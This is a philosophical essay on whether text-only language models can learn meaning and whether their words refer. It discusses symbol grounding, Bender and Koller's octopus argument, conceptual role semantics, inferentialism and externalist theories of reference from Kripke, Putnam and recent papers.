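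In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned the Chinese room into a question about learning. A Chinese speaker who reads the room's replies supplies their meaning from her own knowledge. The meaning of the symbols is therefore, in Harnad's words, "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). He asked how symbols could have meaning for the system itself, and called this the symbol grounding problem. Grounding is whatever connects a symbol to the thing it is about. He illustrated the problem with someone trying to learn Chinese from only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition consists of more characters that the learner has to look up, and so on.

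A toy dictionary of five English words shows what the learner lacks. It defines a kettle as a vessel to boil water in, a vessel as something that holds water, and water as what people pour into a vessel. To boil is to turn water into steam, and steam is what water becomes when you boil it. Leaving out the small words, the definitions depend on each other like this:

| Word | Words needed to understand its definition |
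|---|---|
| kettle | vessel, boil, water |
| vessel | water |
| water | vessel |
| boil | water, steam |
| steam | water, boil |

A learner who starts with none of the five words will only be led from one unknown word to another. A learner who has encountered water can work out "vessel" but gets no further, because "boil" and "steam" are defined in terms of each other. If she has encountered both water and steam, she can work out the other three words, first "vessel", then "boil", and finally "kettle", even if she has never seen a kettle. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) and *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) examine how many words in real dictionaries a person must likewise know by other means to learn the rest from definitions.

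Even given Harnad's problem, then, a system could learn a great deal from text. Some words need a connection to the world that definitions don't supply, but the rest can get theirs through those words. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad aimed the problem only at older AI systems, which worked by applying rules to symbols, whereas Searle aimed his argument at neural networks too. Harnad proposed solving the problem by joining the symbols to a network that processes sensory input, which would link a basic stock of words to what things look like and to the features that put them in one category or another.

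A text-only model has more to work with than a dictionary, since ordinary writing also reports what happened to particular objects, such as a kettle. Harnad admits he is surprised by how much a system can do with text alone. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he suggests that constraints that emerge in language at a very large scale may help ChatGPT do so much better than expected. He still holds that ChatGPT lacks direct sensorimotor grounding, a link to things through perceiving and handling them.

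### The octopus

Bender and Koller combine Searle's question with Harnad's. They ask whether a system could acquire meaning if both its training and its later use involve only form, and they define their terms with some care:

- Meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I. Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains each pair (e, i) in which people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i.
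- Understanding is the process of retrieving i given e.
- Conventional meaning is what stays constant across all the contexts in which people might use an expression. A language such as English provides a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs expressions with their conventional meanings s.

A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve, such as passing on a fact, getting someone to do something, or being sociable. Suppose a father says "The kettle is hot" to a child who is reaching for it. The conventional meaning is roughly that a certain kettle has a high temperature. His intent is to stop the child from touching it. The child has to reconstruct the conventional meaning, then use the situation and her guesses about her father's state of mind to work out his intent. Bender and Koller assume that conventional meanings have interpretations, for example a way of testing them for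 truth against a model of the world, but otherwise take no side between theories of conventional meaning.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is extremely intelligent and very good at statistics but knows no English and cannot see the islands. Over time it learns to predict B's replies very accurately. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

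The octopus does well at small talk, which mostly has a social purpose and only needs to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions and asks for B's opinion. The octopus cannot build the catapult because it does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to answer similar messages that way. A may be satisfied, but only because she assumes the sender meant something by it. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would now fail, because a useful answer requires matching words to real objects and reasoning about them. They gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

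That answer is now weaker evidence than it was. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of Bender and Koller's prompts on GPT-3, the next model in the series. With some coaxing, it produced reasonable advice about bears. It also answered arithmetic questions correctly, although Bender and Koller had argued that no pure language model could do even simple arithmetic. The essay treats the catapult and bear examples as illustrations, not tests. Bender wrote that the point was to show what is missing from the octopus's input, however convincing its replies are.

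The octopus can also help A more than the story suggests. If B always patched leaking roofs with palm leaves, the octopus may correctly predict that B would recommend them, and A will learn how to mend her roof. The octopus would then have conveyed a fact to her without understanding the message, by Bender and Koller's definition or any other.

### Which premise carries the weight

Without the octopus, the argument runs as follows:

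1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, either communicative intents or conventional meanings that have interpretations.
2. A system can learn such a relation only if its training data carry enough information about which expressions go with what.
3. The training data of a text-only model consist of expressions alone.
4. Expressions alone do not carry enough information about what they go with.
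5. Therefore a text-only model cannot learn meaning.

Data can carry information about things that do not appear in them. A record of a kettle's temperature contains no flame, but it shows when somebody lit the gas. So even though one half of each pair never appears in the data, the conclusion does not follow from the definition of meaning and the third premise, which establish only that nobody has given the model any pairs. It also depends on the fourth premise, which Bender and Koller assert when they write that in pure form "there is not sufficient signal" to learn either relation. They also call the language on the cable a "projection" of what A and B intended and grant that whatever the octopus has learned reflects those intentions, thereby conceding that text carries some information about meaning. How much it carries depends on how people's words vary with their intentions and surroundings,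 which cannot be settled *a priori*. Other researchers have since formalized the octopus argument mathematically to state conditions under which it holds.

A defender could reply that only someone who already knows about gas and water can infer a flame from a list of temperatures. This is a good reply, and it makes the fourth premise more plausible for words like "coconut" than for language as a whole.

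Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the correct Java code on GitHub, without any examples of the programs running. They take a program's meaning to be the function from its inputs to its outputs, and they say the model could not learn this. However, published code often includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that the meaning of Java could conceivably be learned from these, but only by a learner whose developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. It is not obvious why a good predictor would need that equipment, since working out what the programs do would help it predict the tests. Java inputs and outputs, unlike a coconut, can themselves be written down, so little of what the model needs lies beyond text.

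The conclusion can also be read as needing no evidence, so that nothing a model does could count against it. *To Dissect an Octopus* reports that Bender has called it a category error to credit a system that has only seen form with an understanding of meaning. Bender and Koller come close to this reading when they discuss translation models trained on separate, unmatched texts in two languages. They write that if these models became as accurate as those trained on matched translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but one could instead conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding. Someone who draws that second conclusion keeps the thesis but gives up using it to predict what models will fail to do.

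They also appeal to research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and babies learning English picked up the sounds of Mandarin from a person in the room but not from a recording. But television provides pictures as well as speech, so these children had more than form and still did not learn. The studies suggest that young children need to interact with other people. A learner that goes through vastly more text by a different method may not need this.

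### The Thai library

In *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, a lecture at a Toronto hospital, Bender (2023) put the listener in the octopus's place. The listener is in the National Library of Thailand, with unlimited time and Thai food but nobody to talk to. Someone has removed every document that contains pictures or any writing other than Thai. Bender asked whether the listener could learn Thai under these conditions.

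Bender considers what you might try. You could look for an illustrated encyclopaedia, but those have been removed. You could search for short sequences that recur everywhere and guess that they are grammatical words. You could also look for a book that is obviously a translation of one you know well. She concludes that only the strategies that bring in outside information work.

The library example rules out two explanations for the failure, the limited intelligence of an octopus and a shortage of text. It also shows vividly how little the shape of a word reveals to someone who cannot read the script. But to recognise a Thai translation of *Alice in Wonderland*, you would have to find in the Thai text a pattern of names, repetitions and dialogue that matches the story you remember. The pattern must already be there, and you then use your memory of the book to identify what it is a pattern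 of. As in Harnad's result, a few connections from outside the text would let a reader interpret a great deal.

Our sense that we would get nowhere in the experiment is good evidence about what people could learn, but a less reliable guide to how much structure there is to find. A person in a library would tire after a few thousand pages and could not keep track of how every word combines with every other, whereas a language model does something like this over trillions of words.

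### Meaning as conceptual role

Bender (2025) still presents the argument, basing it on the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's idea that a language is a system of signs, each pairing a form with a meaning. But for Saussure, that meaning is a concept, not an object. If a word's meaning depends on how its concept relates to other concepts, text may record much of that meaning.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) make this reply in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They argue that the octopus test assumes that meaning depends on reference, and that many words are counterexamples. No perpetual motion machine has ever existed, and according to physics none could, yet anyone who understands the phrase "perpetual motion machine" can reason with it. Such a machine would run for ever without fuel, which would break the law of conservation of energy, so an inventor who offers to sell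 you one is mistaken or dishonest. A waterwheel that pumped its own water back uphill and ground corn as well would count as one, but a solar-powered toy would not, since it gets its energy from the sun. The phrase "king of San Francisco" also refers to nothing, so if meaning were only reference, the two phrases would mean the same.

A concept's conceptual role is its place in such a network of inferences and associations. People write down steps like those just given, so a text-only model could learn them. Harnad could accept every step, though. Human readers have seen machines and felt things move, and they form the idea of the impossible machine from concepts already connected to the world. The example shows that one phrase can have meaning without a referent, but not that a whole language could.

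Piantadosi and Hill's other main example is the postage stamp, which somebody pays for and attaches to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. Stamps are usually small pieces of gummed paper, but a country could issue stamps made of glass, or stamps bigger than a house for very large parcels, and intelligent ants might use a scent. No collection of past stamps would settle whether these are stamps, but their role does. If the concept of payment changes, as it did when credit cards came in, the concept of a stamp changes with it. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that people can work out what a word refers to because they know the right relationships. This seems right for stamps, but it works only for a person who can recognise a letter or a payment.

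They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, important for some concepts and not for others. On this view, the octopus has an incomplete concept of a coconut, just as people had an incomplete concept of water before they knew that it was H₂O. But the comparison understates what the octopus lacks, because people who knew no chemistry could still find water by looking for it, whereas the octopus has no way of finding a coconut.

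Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can reveal conceptual roles because people's concepts produced the text. Similarly, scientists could build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon because gravity produced its movements. They also cite a result about dynamical systems, which are systems whose state changes over time according to a rule. Researchers can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of one changing quantity. The result does not carry over directly to text, because writers do not follow a fixed rule and they lie, joke and copy each other. Piantadosi and Hill use it only to show that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner can recover from limited data. This is a reason to be less confident in the conclusions drawn from the octopus and library stories, but it does not show that text contains enough information to learn meaning.

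Bender and Koller could still say that conceptual roles are irrelevant, since they defined meaning in terms of what speakers intend. Piantadosi and Hill distinguish two kinds of intent. A system's words have semantic intent if they come from an internal representation of what the words mean, and pragmatic intent if the system is planning to achieve something with them. Piantadosi and Hill think that large models have semantic intent to the extent that they have learned conceptual roles, and that they probably have an implicit form of planning too. Both claims are about a model's internal workings, so an argument about its training data alone cannot refute them. *Understanding AI* (2024) defends a similar view, and concludes that language models understand what they generate "at least in an elementary sense".

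### Inferentialism

The American philosopher Robert Brandom developed a stricter version of the idea that meaning depends on connections between sentences. His inferentialism explains the meaning of a sentence by the inferences that a community treats as correct. If you say that the kettle is boiling, you commit yourself to saying that the water in it is hot, you give up the right to say that the kettle is empty, and other people can hold you to this. The connections are therefore rules about what a speaker ought to say next, which may differ from what speakers usually say.

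Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply Brandom's inferentialism to language models. They think it suits them because it starts with public rules for using words rather than the contents of minds, so nobody has to decide first whether a model has intentions. They reject the rival theory that the meaning of a sentence is its truth conditions. They argue that truth in a language model is relative to its training data, so the rival theory would imply that a model produces language without meaning, which they find counterintuitive. This last step assumes that a model's output has meaning of its own, which Bender and Koller deny, and many people find their view intuitive.

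Arai and Tsugawa need a source of rules, and they find it in the human rankings used in post-training. From these, a second network, called a reward model, learns to score responses so that the preferred one comes out higher. Its loss for each comparison is

−ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r₁ is the score of the response that people preferred and r₂ is the score of the other. If the scores are 2 and 1, then σ(1) is about 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. If the reward model reverses the scores, σ(−1) is about 0.27 and the loss rises to about 1.31. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Arai and Tsugawa draw on this to develop a consensus theory of truth for language models, on which truth depends on agreement rather than on matching the facts.

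Human approval is part of the training here, and it is closer to a rule than frequency is. But the signal records only which answer someone preferred, and people may prefer an answer because it is polite or repeats a mistake they share. If all the raters believed that the Great Wall of China is visible from the moon, that would be true on a simple consensus theory. The proposal also doesn't answer Bender and Koller's claim about models trained only on text, because if rules come only from human feedback, those models have no rules.

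### Can roles supply what is missing?

**Holism.** If the meaning of a word depends on its connections to all the others, then changing any connection changes every meaning. Two people who disagree about how kettles work would not mean the same thing by "kettle", or strictly by any other word. A model could never share our meanings, but neither could other people who disagree with us. One way to avoid this result is to say that only some connections fix the meaning. *Language Models and Meaning* argues that a text-only model could not tell which ones. "A scalpel is a surgical instrument" is true because of what "scalpel" means, and "A scalpel is sharp" is true because of what scalpels are like, but the model would treat both just as probable sentences. The essay overstates this, because text does contain some clues to the difference. People write about blunt scalpels that need replacing,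 but nobody writes about scalpels that turned out not to be instruments.

Piantadosi and Hill's position is stronger without the demand for identical meanings. They describe concepts as growing richer over time, with no sharp point at which "water" became meaningful. Conceptual roles can then be more or less alike, and a model's concept of a kettle can resemble ours in some respects but not others. But then the question "Does the model know what 'kettle' means?" no longer has a yes-or-no answer.

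The philosopher Ned Block was one of the main developers of conceptual role semantics. Millière and Buckner point out that, in his version, a concept's role also includes its connections to sensory input and to behaviour. For example, part of the role of "hot" is that people come to believe a kettle is hot when they touch it, and then pull their hand away. A text-only model has neither connection in any straightforward sense. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) likewise holds that even inferentialism needs some interaction with the world, for example to link the sight of a cat with the words "This is a cat". So conceptual role semantics, which seemed to explain how text-only models could learn meaning, requires something close to Harnad's grounding in the form its own supporters gave it.

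Newer systems can meet the requirement more easily. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes language models that take actions, observe the effects and use the feedback to change what they do next. Such a system's inputs and outputs affect each other, but if it only edits files, its contact with physical objects such as kettles is still indirect.

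For some words, conceptual role is enough to fix what they contribute to the truth of sentences. Suppose that a community uses an unfamiliar sign, ∘, between sentences. Its members infer both p and q from "p ∘ q", and they infer "p ∘ q" from p and q together. Assume that these inferences never lead from truth to falsehood. Then "p ∘ q" is true exactly when p and q are both true, so the sign means "and". An observer could work this out from written arguments without learning what any of the sentences is about.

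"Kettle" is different because its inferences lead to "vessel", "water" and "hot", and we can use them to work out what a kettle must be only if we already know what those words stand for. Even for "and", we had to assume that the inferences preserve truth, which is a fact about how sentences relate to the world and not only to one another. According to Millière and Buckner, Block himself wondered whether conceptual role is content or only helps determine it. The second option fits these examples better. A word's role narrows down what it could be about, but for ordinary nouns something else has to settle what the word refers to.

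**Association and inference.** "Kettle" and "tea" often occur together, but neither follows from the other. *To Dissect an Octopus* cites a test by the linguist Allyson Ettinger that distinguishes association from inference. She gave BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words, sentences with a gap. Its top two suggestions for "A robin is a __" were "bird" and "robin". For "A robin is not a __" they were "robin" and "bird". BERT had learned the association but ignored the "not". The essay cautions, however, that predicting a word is a different task from asserting a truth, and that people seldom write down obvious facts, so a model may have information that its predictions do not show.

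More capable models handle simple negation, but Millière and Buckner worry that even a system that always moved from "The kettle is boiling" to "The water is hot" might only simulate an inference, because an inference is subject to rules and can be wrong. Pretraining rewards a model for matching what people wrote, including any fallacies common in the text. But the text also contains objections to bad arguments, so the model can learn which steps draw criticism. Inferentialists will then ask whether the model is answerable for its steps, as a speaker is. Bender raises the same concern from the sceptical side in her lecture, where she complains that generated text can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for it. If Brandom is right that rules depend on how a community treats its speakers, examining the model alone will not settle whether it is answerable.

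### The redescription fallacy

Some critics argue against understanding in language models without addressing these questions, by describing the models in unimpressive terms. They risk what *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an earlier survey by Millière and Buckner, calls the redescription fallacy. A critic commits it by arguing that a system cannot have some capacity just because its workings can be described as next-token prediction, which is what it was trained to do, or as a lot of multiplication. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is only a set of hammers hitting strings, and a brain could not think because it is only a set of cells firing. The argument becomes valid if the critic adds evidence that no system of that description could have the capacity.

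*Language Models and Meaning* commits the fallacy when it explains that a model outputs "A scalpel is sharp" because "is sharp" is a likely continuation, not because the model infers it. The model may have calculated that likelihood by doing something that deserves to be called inference. The remark that a chatbot is "just autocomplete" has the same fault when people offer it as a reason. Bender's description of a language model as a "stochastic parrot", which stitches together bits of language without reference to meaning, would be fallacious as an argument in its own right, but not as a summary of what she thinks the octopus argument has shown.

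Searle offers more than a redescription, since the room is supposed to show that no amount of rule-following could produce understanding. Whether he avoids the fallacy depends on his answer to the systems reply. If that answer fails, he has shown only that the part of the system he played does not understand Chinese, which leaves open whether the whole system does. Neither Harnad nor Bender and Koller commit the fallacy, because they argue from what is missing in the learner's data. A proof that the data lack the necessary information would make such an argument valid.

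Piantadosi and Hill go too far in the other direction when they write that neither a system's training data nor its architecture would let us conclude anything about which meanings it has. If a model's training text contained no Basque and nothing about Basque, we could be sure, without looking inside the model, that it lacked the meanings of Basque words.

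## Whether a language model's words refer to things

Externalist philosophers hold that a word such as "kettle" refers to what it does because of facts outside the speaker's head, chiefly the word's history. If they are right, a language model may not have to work out from its training text what words refer to, because the words could keep the reference they had for the people who wrote it.

### Kripke and the name "Peano"

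On an older view, a name refers to whoever fits the description that a speaker associates with it. "Bismarck", for example, would refer to whoever was the first Chancellor of the German Empire. The American philosopher Saul Kripke argued against this view in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). His argument from ignorance is that speakers often know too little about a person to single them out. Somebody who can say only that Richard Feynman was a physicist still refers to Feynman by his name, although the description fits thousands of people. His argument from error is that a speaker's description may fit the wrong person. Many people know of Giuseppe Peano only as the man who discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, but Richard Dedekind discovered them first. If the older view were correct, people who say that Peano discovered the axioms would be saying something true about Dedekind, but they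 are actually saying something false about Peano.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give a more extreme version. A student called Luke first learns of Peano from a one-sentence article, which states that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. The message is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. But it could only be false if "Peano" in the message refers to Peano and not to the man who proved the theorem. The word might refer to Peano because Luke thinks of him as the person whose contemporaries called him "Peano". Following Kripke, Mandelkern and Linzen rule out this explanation by supposing that everyone called both men "Georg Kreisel" in their lifetimes and that the names we use came later. Luke would still be talking about Peano in that case.

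Kripke's alternative was that names reach their bearers through a chain of speakers. Somebody gives a thing a name, other people pick the name up, and still others learn it from them. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, states the theory as two conditions. A speaker's use of a name refers to an object if:

1. the speaker belongs to a chain of speakers that leads back to an event in which someone gave the object that name, and
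2. each speaker in the chain intended to use the name for the same thing as the people they learned it from.

Kripke used an example to show why he wanted the second condition. If you hear about Napoleon, like the name and give it to your pet aardvark, your use of the name is causally linked to the emperor, but you are not talking about him. Much of the dispute over language models is about whether they can meet this condition, and whether they need to.

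### Twin Earth, elms and an ant

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that what many common nouns refer to also depends on facts outside the speaker's head. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that looks exactly like ours and whose inhabitants speak what sounds like English. The clear liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, which nobody can tell from H₂O without chemistry. Before either planet had chemistry, people on both had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but Putnam held that they were referring to different liquids. It's more natural to say that chemists discovered something about the stuff people were already calling "water" than to say that the word only came to mean H₂O once chemists had analysed it.

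People on both planets also made the same inferences with "water", so conceptual role alone does not fix reference. Libraries written on the two planets before chemistry could match letter for letter, and a language model trained on one would be identical to a model trained on the other. An externalist can still say that "water" refers to H₂O in one model's output and to XYZ in the other's.

In Putnam's other well-known example, you cannot tell an elm from a beech and believe the same things about both. If you point at an elm and say "This is a beech", you are wrong, so your word "beech" must refer to beeches. Putnam explained this by what he called the division of linguistic labour. Some people in a community can tell the trees apart, and the rest of us use the words for whatever those experts would apply them to.

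A mark can resemble something without referring to it. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam described an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill or a picture of him, and Putnam denied that its trail represents him. Mandelkern and Linzen adapt the example to writing. In their version, ants at a picnic wander into a pattern that spells out the same sentence about Peano that Luke sends by text message. Although the shapes match, no history connects the ants' marks to Peano.

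### A history for the training text

Is the output of a language model more like Luke's message or like the ants' trail? Mandelkern and Linzen argue as follows:

1. The shape of a string of symbols does not determine what it refers to.
2. Luke refers to Peano without having met him, without being able to tell him from Gödel, and without knowing anything of substance about him. So a speaker does not need such experiences, abilities or beliefs in order to refer.
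3. What links Luke's word to Peano is its natural history, the chain of causes and uses that runs from Peano to Luke.
4. The text that developers use to train a language model consists of words that have natural histories.
5. If a model's use of a word continues that history in the right way, the word refers in the model's output, even if the model has no access to the history.

In their 2023 preprint, Mandelkern and Linzen asked whether a model belongs to a linguistic community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. In the published version, they ask whether the model's own use goes back to him through the right kind of chain. Their evidence that it does is that chatbots interact with people in fairly ordinary linguistic ways. They regard this only as a reason to presume that models meet the condition in step 5, and do not claim to have proved it.

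This argument largely doesn't challenge Bender and Koller's octopus example, because it addresses a different question. Bender and Koller asked whether a system could learn the relation between words and things, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the system's words have that relation to things. An octopus that had learned the word "coconut" from the cable might send a message about coconuts and still be unable to recognise one.

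Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish a thick and a thin version of the claim that referring requires intentions. On the thick version, a speaker has to intend a word to refer to whatever fits her substantive beliefs. Luke's case refutes this, since his beliefs fit Gödel. On the thin version, she has to intend, perhaps only implicitly, to use the word as her community does. Children do this without knowing what a speech community is. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model could have such an intention, and warn against requiring more of a model than of a child.

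They end with a person called Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" and repeats the false claim about Peano. Most people would probably agree that Izzy refers to Peano, but this may be because he is a human being who wants to get out. The case is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference, but it doesn't show that a system without wants or intentions could refer.

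### Why "water" does not refer to oxygen

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag questions whether natural history explains reference even for people. He relies on the view that every explanation answers a contrastive question, "Why this rather than that?", by citing a difference between the two. Suppose John has paresis, a disease that develops in about one in ten people with untreated syphilis and in nobody else. We can explain why John has it and his friends José and Maryan do not by pointing out that only John had untreated syphilis. That fact would not explain why John has paresis and another untreated patient does not.

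Natural history does explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, since there has never been any XYZ around here. But it does not explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen:

| Candidate | Present in the history of "water" on Earth? | Does "water" refer to it? |
|---|---|---|
| H₂O | yes | yes |
| XYZ | no | no |
| oxygen | yes | no |

Every sample of water that anyone has ever talked about contained oxygen. If the use of "water" goes back to H₂O through a causal chain, it goes back to oxygen too, and whoever first named water was in the presence of both. One possible reply is that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" for pure samples of H₂O but not for pure samples of oxygen. But chemists also use "water" for drinking water, and even in the laboratory the purity they expect depends on the experiment. To defer to exactly the right uses, speakers would need the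 beliefs and discriminating abilities that natural history was supposed to make unnecessary.

Ostertag is right that history alone does not fix reference, but it is less clear that this counts against language models in particular. Presumably "water" refers to the liquid and not to one of its ingredients because people were interested in the liquid, which they drank and washed in. Their interests helped settle what the word refers to before any language model used it, so a model would not have to settle this again if it could borrow the word from them. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if the model had the right intentions, or if borrowing a word did not require deference to its other users. He doubts whether either condition holds.

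### The internalist rejoinder

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, defend internalism, the view that a word's meaning depends on the speaker's mind. They accept that a causal history may connect "Peano" to Peano, but object that names and words for natural kinds make up a small part of language. The history of "democracy" or "love" does not lead back to an object that somebody once named. "Here" normally refers to the speaker's location, but it is hard to say where a language model is. "Us" and "them" depend on whom the speaker has in mind. A history of use is not enough for these words, so Mandelkern and Linzen's argument covers at most part of what a model writes.

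Baggio and Murphy also criticise externalism itself. They think that even if water's chemistry helps determine what "water" refers to, it is a fact about speakers' minds that the word works this way and not like "here" or "bachelor". They agree with the philosopher P. F. Strawson that, strictly speaking, people rather than words refer to things. They say a language model lacks the mental systems that connect language with the world in human speakers.

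To show that history is not what matters, they imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that accidentally spell out English sentences. They think it obvious that this model would have no philosophical importance, even if it were as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia. An externalist would agree and can explain why, since the people who wrote Peano's Wikipedia article were connected to him, but nothing connects him to the ants' trails. It is harder to explain why the two models should differ if everything depends on what a text triggers in a reader's mind. The example is therefore better evidence for externalism than against it.

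Baggio and Murphy still want model output to be true or false. If a generated biography states that Peano taught in Bologna, people need to be able to call that a mistake, and they could not if the text were about nobody. Baggio and Murphy therefore say that the text is *about* Peano, in the sense that it has the same subject matter it would have if a person had written it, although neither the model nor its words refer to him. For a reader who wants to check the biography, this differs little from reference, and the remaining disagreement is about the system that produced the text.

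### The argument that model output means nothing

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reach the much stronger conclusion that a language model's words have no literal meaning. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have these intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. In one example, Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes it is an animal, but it is a piece of sports equipment. Everyone else can see this and assumes she means the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that what she said is still false, because she meant the animal. If so, the meaning of her word depended on her intention even though nobody could have guessed it. The same goes for "She was wearing her red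 glasses" when two women have been mentioned, and for "There is something in the boot", where "boot" means a shoe in Canada but could mean the trunk of a car in Britain. They extend the point to all words, arguing that any string of sounds could belong to countless possible languages and that the speaker's attitudes determine which one she is speaking.

They don't require anyone to think about conventions while talking. Sita's intention can be implicit, and consists in the fact that one of her concepts, the one for the animal, caused her to say "bat". For the second premise, they give several reasons why a model has nothing comparable:

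- Many tokens are pieces of words that mean nothing.
- A transformer can process sequences of amino acids as easily as English, and nothing tells it which it has been given.
- Developers train models to predict tokens, so any implicit intention a model had would be an intention to predict tokens.
- A model gives "bat" the same vector whether the word concerns an animal or a piece of equipment.

The last claim is true of the embedding with which processing starts, but not of the vectors in later layers. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work on BERT, the model that fills in gaps, which found that the vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. They suggest that this could settle, without appeal to intentions, whether "kiwi" in a generated sentence refers to a fruit or a bird. The clusters may do what Sita's two concepts do, which is to select one of the meanings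 that "bat" already has in English, though they do not by themselves connect a word to living birds. The remark about training to predict tokens has a different weakness, since it comes close to the redescription fallacy.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that people can learn a lot from a chatbot's outputs even if the outputs are meaningless, because readers treat the text as though a competent speaker had written it and supply an "ersatz meaning". For example, when a chatbot is asked for a mammal that can fly and answers "the bat", readers assume the word means the animal, since the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and false, and they gain a true belief. This can explain why readers benefit from the pretence. But it also implies that a chatbot that calls the bat a bird has not made a false statement, because meaningless text can't state anything. Most people who check a chatbot's answers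 would find this hard to accept.

### Can design do the work of an intention?

Koch accepts that language models have no intentions, but he denies that this prevents them from borrowing reference. On his reading, Kripke's second condition is needed because people can give a name they have heard to something else, so something has to ensure that they continue the existing practice. In people, an intention does this. Koch thinks a speaker needs that intention only when she first picks up the name, and that later it is enough that she doesn't intend to use the name differently. Developers build a language model to use words as they are used in its training text, and the model cannot decide to do otherwise. So he thinks the model's design keeps it to the existing practice, as an intention does for a person.

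In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green objects to the claim that models use words in the same way as people. His reasons are that models represent words as vectors derived from statistics, which people may not do, and that a model cannot look at a beach ball and describe it as red. Koch replies that he was not comparing how models and people work internally. He adds that reference does not require a speaker to be able to see things or perform every kind of speech act, since a person who could never apologise or warn anyone could still use names. This reply seems right, given Kripke's argument that people can refer to things they could not identify.

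Green has a better objection to Koch's reading of the second condition. Suppose a woman seems to be talking about Barack Obama, but when we ask whom she means, she says she didn't intend to refer to anyone. We would begin to doubt that she had been talking about him, even though she had no *contrary* intention. Green therefore thinks the condition requires a positive intention, which can be implicit.

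Green's own argument that model output has meaning does not rely on Kripke's theory. The British philosopher J. L. Austin used the term "phatic act" for uttering words as words of a certain language with a certain grammar. Green could perform a phatic act by uttering the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without understanding it, as long as he was sensitive to the fact that it consists of a noun and a verb. The words would still mean that the dog barks, and if a dog was barking, he would have said something true. If dust happened to settle into the same shapes, it would not form words. Since language models are sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words carry the usual linguistic meaning. Unlike Koch's argument, this one applies to "if" and "every" as well as to names.

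Koch answers that phatic acts need intentions too. If a fluent speaker coughs and it sounds exactly like "go", she has not said "go". Austin's definition also requires a person to utter words *as* belonging to a language, which Koch takes to mean intending them to belong to it. However, the cough has nothing to do with the speaker's knowledge of English, whereas a model produces "go" because of how English speakers have used it. So the example shows that resemblance is insufficient, as it was with the ants, but not that an intention is necessary.

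Koch also needs to say which practice a model continues. Suppose you tell a chatbot that your aardvark is called Napoleon and ask how often Napoleon should have a bath. It will answer about the aardvark, as a person would, despite the books about the emperor in its training text. Koch could say that the model has borrowed the name from you. But then what its words refer to depends on the conversation as well as the training text, and a general design to imitate human usage explains the result only if the system reliably keeps the two Napoleons apart. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever face a similar difficulty. On their theory, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe it, a name used by a system refers to the dominant causal source of the information the system received in training, and no intention is needed. If most of the text about people called Muhammad were about the boxer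 Muhammad Ali, a chatbot that told another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer.

### Copies, and names that nobody has used before

The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, by Lederman and Mahowald, develops this into a position called bibliotechnism, which holds that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that any meaning in their output derives from the text people wrote. For example, if a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, though nobody intended to make the copy.

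Language models also write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald explain these with a simple program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name at random. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, but it is meaningful because the program copied the name from one place and kept the structure of a meaningful sentence from another. A program that drew single words at random could produce the same sentence by a fluke, but they judge that it would then mean nothing. They think that language models resemble the first program because a model's output depends on whether its training text was intelligible, so a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

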